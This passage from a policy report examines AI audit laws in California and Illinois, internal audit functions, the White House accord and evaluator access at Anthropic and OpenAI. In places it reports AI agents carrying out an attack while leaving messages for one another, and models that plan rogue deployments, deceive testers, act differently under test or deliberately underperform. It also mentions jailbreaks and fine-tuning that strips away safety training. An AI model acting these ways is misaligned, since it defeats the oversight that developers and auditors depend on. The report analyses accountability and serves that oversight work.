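SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier. An auditor can apply to the same agency for recognition as an independent verification organization (IVO) by showing expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider the applicant's technical staff, its handling of conflicts and its independence from the companies it assesses. The applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from a company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result.

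The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its status, taking account of conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding. The law does not require IVOs to send either body their findings about any particular company.

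Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a developer to be audited. SB 813 explicitly rules out any such duty under its provisions, and AB 1405 applies only once someone offers or conducts an audit. Marlow could therefore release its model in California without hiring an auditor. If it wanted its safeguards checked, it could hire a registered auditor that is not an IVO.

SB 813 had been a more ambitious bill. In its 2025 form, the Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, according to a California Senate analysis. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California,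 a group of lawyers who represent injured people, opposed the bill.

The enacted version makes an audit that follows a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. If the victims of a biological attack sued Marlow and Marlow produced a favourable report from Tern, the court could weigh the report with the other evidence but would not have to presume that Marlow had been careful. Mondaq suggests that an audit might count in a developer's favour, but acknowledges that the clause's exact meaning is unclear. A court might well have considered such a report anyway, so the clause may add little to a developer's reasons for buying an audit. A cautious company lawyer might even advise against one, because a critical report could give the victims written evidence that Marlow knew of the fault.

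Legislators also removed the state's power to set standards. In July 2026, the bill still would have created a commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and more demanding ones for safety, according to a California Assembly analysis. Amendments on 24 August deleted the commission and the standards and added the passage making audits voluntary. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed these changes but still thought it was too early for California to have its own system for IVOs.

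The table compares the three state laws.

| Power | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the audit | The legislature, every year | Nobody | Nobody |
| Set the standard | Mostly the developer, through its framework | State law, for the duties under audit | Mostly the IVO, which proposes its own methods |
| Choose the auditor | The developer | The audited company, from the register | The developer, if it wants an IVO |
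| Pay | The developer, but not by result | Usually the audited company | The developer may pay market rates, but not by result |
| Obtain evidence | The auditor, by law | The auditor, by agreement | The IVO, by agreement |
| Publish | The developer, after redactions | No duty; the report goes to the audited company | No duty to publish findings |
| Act on the findings | The Attorney General may sue over breaches | Nobody, under this law | Courts may weigh the audit in a lawsuit |
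| Supervise auditors | Nobody | The state agency, which may remove them | The state agency, which may end their status |

### What California may require next

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which told the agency to implement them faster. Together with the Illinois law, the main dates are now:

- 1 May 2027: California publishes the requirements for becoming an IVO, eight months before the deadline in SB 813.
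- 1 December 2027: California opens its register of auditors, 13 months before the deadline in AB 1405.
- 1 January 2028: Illinois's audit duty begins.
- 1 January 2029: California's ban on unregistered auditors begins. The order did not change this date.

If California meets its deadlines, developers looking for an auditor to comply with Illinois law will be able to consult California's new register. Illinois does not require them to, but a company that hires an unregistered auditor might have to explain why.

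In the order, Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether to change the law to make large developers let IVOs work inside their laboratories and verify their safety frameworks, and whether to require a "kill switch" for frontier models. Four outside experts advised the agency, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies AI law and regulation.

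The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. It recommends that the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Legislators had removed state-written standards from SB 813 less than three months earlier. Under the proposal, state officials could also order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Neither California nor Illinois has that power under its new audit laws.

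Under the recommendations, IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or technical competence. The report also suggests that California consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported. Assignment would reduce that pressure. Developers would still pay the auditors' fees, and the state would add a surcharge to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

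These recommendations will bind developers and auditors only if legislators turn them into law, and legislators cannot introduce new bills until they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Newsom is about to leave office, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", which he could do without requiring audits.

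## What can developers check for themselves?

Developers can check almost everything an outside auditor would want to see, and can do it sooner. Their staff work with a model from the start of training, know its safeguards well, and can rerun a test the same afternoon if a result looks wrong. But their employer may lose a lot of money if they find a serious fault.

### The case for checking from the inside

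The first advantage of internal checks is speed. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) report in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, three could appear between annual audits. An internal team can keep checking throughout the year, and it can examine models that nobody outside the company knows about, such as the internal research model behind most of the July attack.

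Developers also employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models. Outside audit firms may have less technical expertise and know less about a developer's systems, but Gomez and colleagues expect these firms to be better at planning, running and reporting audits.

A developer that hands all its auditing to an outside firm also has to share sensitive material more widely than if it used its own staff, who already work within the company's security. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, and a detailed description of the safeguards could help an attacker get around them.

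These are good reasons for insiders to collect much of the evidence, but weaker reasons for letting them decide whether it is good enough. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who evaluate a model are often the people who built it. They have strong reasons to release it quickly and may unintentionally play down a worrying result. They might also never test for a particular danger, or rely on laboratory results that don't carry over to ordinary use.

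### How an internal audit function would work

In corporate governance, "internal audit" is a permanent function that examines whether a company's risk management works and reports to the board of directors. The term doesn't cover every check that employees carry out. Banks, listed companies and public bodies commonly have an internal audit function. As of 2024, Schuett had found no sign in public information that any frontier developer had one.

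The usual design has three lines. At Marlow, the first line would be the engineers who train the model and build its filter, and they would be responsible for managing the risk. The second would be the safety and security teams, who would help the engineers and challenge their decisions. The third would be internal audit, which would not build or run the safeguards. If the safety team told the board that the filter blocks 96 per cent of dangerous requests, the head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust that figure. For example, it might not hold for other languages if the testers wrote all their requests in English.

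The separation is hard to maintain because the field has so few experts that many suitable auditors will come from the company's own safety teams. Gomez and colleagues warn that these recruits may lack independence if they audit controls they recently helped design, unless the company imposes a cooling-off period.

Internal audit reports directly to the board, typically through its audit committee, because most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. The head of internal audit proposes a plan, which the board approves, and the plan concentrates on the largest risks. Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels:

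- **The model:** whether tests for dangerous capabilities measure what they should, and whether filters hold up against a determined attacker.
- **The surrounding systems:** whether the company protects its weights, controls access to unreleased models, notices misuse and can respond to an incident.
- **Governance:** whether the right people make release decisions, and whether the company follows its own safety framework.

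Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is the most expensive kind of audit and its results go out of date fastest. Governance findings last longer and cost less, but they can be badly misleading on their own. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written incident policies when attackers broke into its systems in 2017, but it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

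Auditors ordinarily review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues think annual reviews suit governance and stable systems, but they want extra reviews after a safety incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. These focused reviews take six to eight weeks. Software could also check logs and access controls continuously. Gomez and colleagues don't recommend auditing everything more often, because each audit takes safety staff away from their main work.

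Professional standards entitle internal auditors to all the information they need. At a frontier developer, that could include the model weights, and every extra person with access adds to the risk of theft. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest that general auditors review policies and governance records while technical specialists examine the weights in a closed environment that prevents them from exporting data. If the company withholds evidence, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. An auditor who sees Marlow's written procedures but cannot interview staff or read incident records can judge whether the procedures are sensible, but not whether staff follow them.

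The company can staff the function itself, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced function in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. For AI developers, Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent internal head who brings in outside specialists when needed. The company can then restrict the most sensitive material to employees, but the specialists will know less about what those employees saw.

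The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing whether their management of systemic risk works, and to ensure the results reach the board or an equivalent body. Each company can decide who does the assessment, so a signatory can comply without setting up an internal audit function.

Even a well-designed internal audit function has narrow powers. Internal auditors can report a fault, recommend a remedy and check later whether anyone applied it, but only management and the board can delay a release. The auditors have no duty to tell the public about faults they find. Their work also depends on their skills, and Schuett found few candidates with expertise in both AI and internal audit.

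### A slower release and a missed warning

Developers sometimes delay a model's release to check it. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks an internal audit function would plausibly have found flaws in the assessment methods, which could have delayed the release by more weeks or months. He argues that a delay can also benefit the company. Alphabet's market value fell by $100 billion after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

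The July attack shows how much a developer can miss despite its access. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report on the incident. An agent had left the first note for other agents on an internal server almost ten weeks before OpenAI made this connection.

OpenAI owned the servers, the logs and the models, so it could inspect them without anyone's permission. Either its staff did not notice the early signs or they did not act on them in time. An internal auditor might have asked beforehand whether anyone would notice agents leaving messages for each other, and how quickly the company could shut the agents down. These are ordinary questions for an audit of monitoring and incident response, though nobody can know whether asking them would have prevented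 the attack.

### When management controls the auditor

Suppose Marlow's internal auditors find the two complete sets of bioweapon instructions three weeks before a major launch. Management could pressure them without openly ordering them to drop the matter. The head of internal audit may want a senior job elsewhere in the company. Her budget for next year may be under discussion, and the engineers who hold the test logs may be too busy with the launch to answer her questions.

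Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and describes staying independent as a constant challenge for every internal audit function. His evidence comes from other industries, but AI developers have at least as much reason to pressure their auditors, since a few months' delay can erase their lead over a competitor.

The standard protection for internal auditors is to have them report to the board. If directors appoint the head of internal audit, set her pay and approve her budget, the chief executive will find it harder to punish her for an unwelcome report. This works only if the directors can stand up to the chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because some directors believed that he had withheld important information. Board members then had to resign after criticism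 inside the company and a public outcry. Many details remain private, so Schuett is cautious in using the episode to argue that boards need their own source of information. The episode also suggests that a board may be unable to use its formal power to overrule a chief executive.

Protected channels for staff are a second defence. An engineer who thinks her manager is hiding a dangerous result could take it to internal audit, which could pass it to the board without naming her. Schuett sees an advantage in keeping such reports inside the company, because the information may be dangerous to publish. But if management has captured the auditors, the engineer would need another route, such as a regulator, and legal protection if she used it.

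Outside reviewers can also check the internal work. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to review its own assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic supplied written answers, interviews and responses to a checklist of assumptions, and METR judged where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. Gomez and colleagues present this as a way to get an outside opinion without handing over the most sensitive material. However, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers and did not inspect the underlying evidence directly. A reviewer working this way can spot weak reasoning but will have trouble noticing if the company left out a test result.

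Together, these protections make internal audit more credible, though more so for some findings than others. Marlow's executives would want to know if a thief could copy the weights, and they would probably help the auditors find out. They would be much less eager to learn that the safeguards on a finished product do not work.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

American policy now relies heavily on internal checks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes in full. On 3 December, they agreed on dates for introducing them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

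| Layer | What each company has committed to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | 31 December 2026 |
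| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensure that problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The internal team resembles an internal audit function, but the accord does not require the company to separate the team from the people who design the controls. The team must also ensure that the company fixes any faults. If its members make the repairs themselves, they will later check their own work.

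The dates are also in an odd order, because each company has to hire its outside auditor a month before its minimum standards for internal controls are due. An audit needs fixed standards, so an auditor who starts in early January may have to wait for them or help the company write them, and helping would give the auditor a stake in them.

The accord includes board oversight and outside review, two of the usual protections against pressure from management, but none of its four layers protects employees who report problems. It also lets each company decide who counts as an independent auditor. According to the National Law Review, it sets no qualifications, independence rules or testing methods for auditors, and gives the government no role in selecting or approving them. Companies do not have to publish the audit reports. The board committee must see that problems get fixed, but the accord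 does not specify what the committee should do if an auditor finds a serious one.

None of this is legally binding. The accord contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Other laws still apply to the signatories. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that falsely told customers it had been audited might therefore face legal action.

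The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Until then, what happens after an audit depends on the company's directors. If Marlow had signed the accord and Tern found the two complete sets of instructions, Tern would report them to a committee of Marlow's board. The committee would have promised to get the filter fixed, but with no deadline. Marlow could release the model before the filter was fixed, without telling anyone what Tern had found.

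## What have AI companies let outside evaluators see and publish?

The White House accord lets each company decide what its outside auditor may see and publish. Some companies had opened their records to evaluators before they signed it. METR examined four developers early in 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to host "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with access to its internal systems. The terms vary a good deal, even between evaluators at the same company.

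### METR's pilot with four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR says each company gave it access to the company's most capable internal model, including the raw "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security measures.

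None of the four companies had the right to approve METR's public report, an improvement on earlier agreements that had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. METR sent all four a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments.

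Each company could leave the pilot without public mention until it approved the release of its information. If Marlow had taken part and disliked its private report, it could have withdrawn, and the public report would have covered the other companies without mentioning Marlow. Each company could also redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some supporting details were removed without a note.

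METR is unusually open about why it accepted this. Its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it says this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It contested relatively few redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A careful author might cut weak claims anyway, but regulators and customers would find the comparisons useful. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure standards for future assessments.

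OpenAI restricted METR's August review of the Hugging Face attack mainly through its scope, which covered only one week.

### The September pledges and the dispute over publication

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators with access like an employee's. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

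A Reuters investigation of 13 October, published in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, described much tougher negotiations in private. Two people familiar with the talks said that as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, and having company employees watch the evaluators work. Barring simultaneous work is a fairly ordinary precaution, though it limits who is available in a field with so few experts. Having employees watch could discourage staff from speaking openly to an evaluator.

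Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

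These replies leave much of the Reuters account unrefuted. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. A company that defines "confidential" broadly enough can remove almost as much by redacting as it could by refusing approval. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. But the claims about the negotiations come from anonymous sources, one of whom said that Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October.

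AI companies and outside evaluators had a problem to solve, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For instance, knowing how much computing power a developer puts into a training run could help a rival copy its strategy, but it could also help an evaluator judge how quickly the developer's models will improve.

On 14 October, METR published its own proposal, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

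### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms the next day in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is developing three tiers of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes as follows:

- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
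- **Third tier:** evaluators have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on similar risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

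Evaluators may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, meaning the design of the underlying networks. Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share details, after internal approval, when they really matter to an assessment. The ban on customer data protects users' privacy, but it also limits what evaluators can check. If Tern had these terms at Marlow, it could read the test logs and question the engineers who built the filter, but it could not read customers' conversations to see whether anyone had already obtained instructions for a bioweapon.

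Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, METR can say so publicly, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. METR's embedded team must also keep its work confidential from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

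SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. For now, SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, although its specialists are the best placed to judge a claim like Marlow's. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

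Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. The announcement described embedded evaluators in general as having access comparable to an employee's. Four weeks later, Anthropic said that its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

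Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Under Anthropic's criteria, independent evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Whether the partnership meets these criteria depends on how much of the money Anthropic spends on Faculty's own work. Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation.

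### What Anthropic removed from METR's November report

METR's 5 November report on Anthropic shows how much a company can redact while leaving the conclusions alone. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between 12 August and 29 October, it reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 staff interviews. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. METR could afford this because it has other funders, and in August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months.

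Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said this project began before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it. Its redaction terms were broader than those for METR's embedded team, because they let Anthropic remove any non-public information.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but warned that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

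METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence, so METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

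These redactions matter more because the report's result isn't clear-cut. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. One of its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it analysed the data. Other researchers might interpret the same material differently, but only METR and Anthropic can see it.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This argument is stronger here than in most audits because the evidence was about how to speed up AI research. But the redactions also protected Anthropic from competitors,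 and outsiders cannot tell which passages it would have cut for safety alone.

The public still learned something new from this access. METR had previously reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, using a version with five redacted passages restored. It had also seen a draft of an internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For the August report, Anthropic again let METR read a private version.

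The public version of the August report was worded with more certainty than the private one. It stated that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

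METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public version of the Risk Report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

### OpenAI's first phase

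On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the assessment, they can see saved copies of models from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Each organisation has its own subject:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
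- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR will choose its own priorities within that run. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models.
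- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

Goodfire's work has the weakest claim to be an independent check. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and in ISO/IEC's vocabulary it could well count as a first-party check. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

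Apollo's strictest terms cover contact with OpenAI's staff. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's team may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with them. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

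The confirmation rule is reasonable because an employee's passing remark may be wrong. But suppose a Marlow engineer tells Tern that the company turned off its bioweapon filter for a week in May. If Marlow declines to confirm this and Tern cannot find the logs, Tern can tell the public only that Marlow refused to confirm something. And if Marlow has not authorised the engineer to talk to Tern, she will have to raise the matter with her employer, which might stop her from speaking.

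OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It can also ask for confidential information to be redacted from Apollo's two public reports, including the evidence for a conclusion. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information or request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for an evaluator's rights to explain its working conditions.

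Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, read their raw chains of thought, and study many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs.

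Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, but it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap because OpenAI traced the July attack mainly to an internal research model. If Transluce found that a similar model deceived its testers, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, so the final decision stays within OpenAI's governance.

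### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of what Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff may describe a problem differently than they would to an assessor. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

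OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The evaluators do not have the access an employee has, though their access may well be deep within each subject. Transluce, which has strong reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, says its own access is "not comparable" to employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study, but he agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI did not mention the pledge and instead linked the programme to the White House accord, which is much easier to satisfy.

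OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

Google and Meta gave METR access to internal models and information for its pilot early in the year, and METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Google, Meta and xAI have also promised under the accord to have an outside auditor or evaluator by 31 December. They could do so on much narrower terms than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

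The table compares five of the arrangements. Developers granted every right listed in it and could offer less next time. Unlike auditors under the Illinois law, these evaluators have no legal right to evidence. They also cannot make a developer act on their findings. Before the OpenAI agreement, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if their findings had little influence on decisions about developing frontier models.

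| Arrangement | Access | Staff contact | Payment | Publication | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four developers | Best internal models, raw reasoning and non-public information | Staff worked with METR on the process | Unclear | No approval of the public report; companies could redact or leave silently | One-month assessment window |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research speed | Internal data, including results for unreleased models | About 15 interviews | None; free use of models | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose this | 11 weeks |
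| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Similar to risk-assessment staff, with three exclusions | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Unclear | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Unclear |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records | Authorised employees only | Unclear | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions and must confirm some staff statements | Four months |
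| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | A point of contact for disputes | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | One report, subject to redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Six weeks |

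## How much access does an audit need?

Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators quite different access, and whether that access is enough depends on what the evaluators are trying to prove. Tern could show that Marlow's model gives out bioweapon instructions by obtaining them once, with an ordinary customer account. It would need far more access to show that the model won't give them out. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, found that they often had too little access, but that the access they needed varied greatly with the subject of their research.

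With "black-box" access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With "white-box" access, the auditor can also inspect and change everything inside the model. "Grey-box" access covers the range between the two. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which is access to the documents, code and data that show how a company built its model and uses it.

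### Queries only

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited, however it works internally. Querying a model is well suited to checking claims about its typical behaviour, such as how often it answers medical questions correctly.

They are much weaker evidence that something never happens. Suppose Marlow repairs its filter, and Tern then sends another thousand disguised requests, all of which are blocked. If each request independently had a probability p of getting through, the chance that all thousand would be blocked is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Tern can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent. After n blocked requests, the highest p it cannot rule out is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is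 close to −3.

After 1,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. If users sent 10 million similar requests, up to about 30,000 could get useful answers. To lower the limit to one in a million, Tern would need three million clean trials.

Even this limit holds only if later requests resemble the ones in the test, but a deliberate attacker looks for the rare wording that works, then reuses it and shares it. Auditors can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues report that such testing has proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour).

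A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Tern's thousand trials would then measure only how the model behaves under test. Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes black-box results as guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice, which is too optimistic for models that can tell a test from real use.

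### Safeguards off, visible reasoning and fine-tuning

When a protected model refuses a request, Tern can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the filter blocked the answer. If Marlow lets Tern switch off the filter and query a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, Tern can test the model and the filter separately. If the model can help with harmful requests under those conditions, it is only as safe as its filter; otherwise, a filter failure is much less dangerous.

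Reading the model's written reasoning can show that an apparent lack of ability is really a refusal or a deliberately poor answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also value this access for detecting dangerous lines of thought. But Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them. Innocent reasoning is therefore weak evidence that there is no problem, though reasoning that describes a plan to deceive the tester is still good evidence of one.

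Prompts can still miss abilities that a little more training would bring out. With fine-tuning access, Tern could train the model on examples Tern chose and test it again. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of some language models with a small number of harmful examples. Fine-tuning is therefore a good test of a claim that a model has no dangerous knowledge left, especially if customers can fine-tune the model or thieves might steal it and do so. It does not show how easily an ordinary user could get at that knowledge, and Tern would have to make sure that its training examples had not taught the model the knowledge it was testing for.

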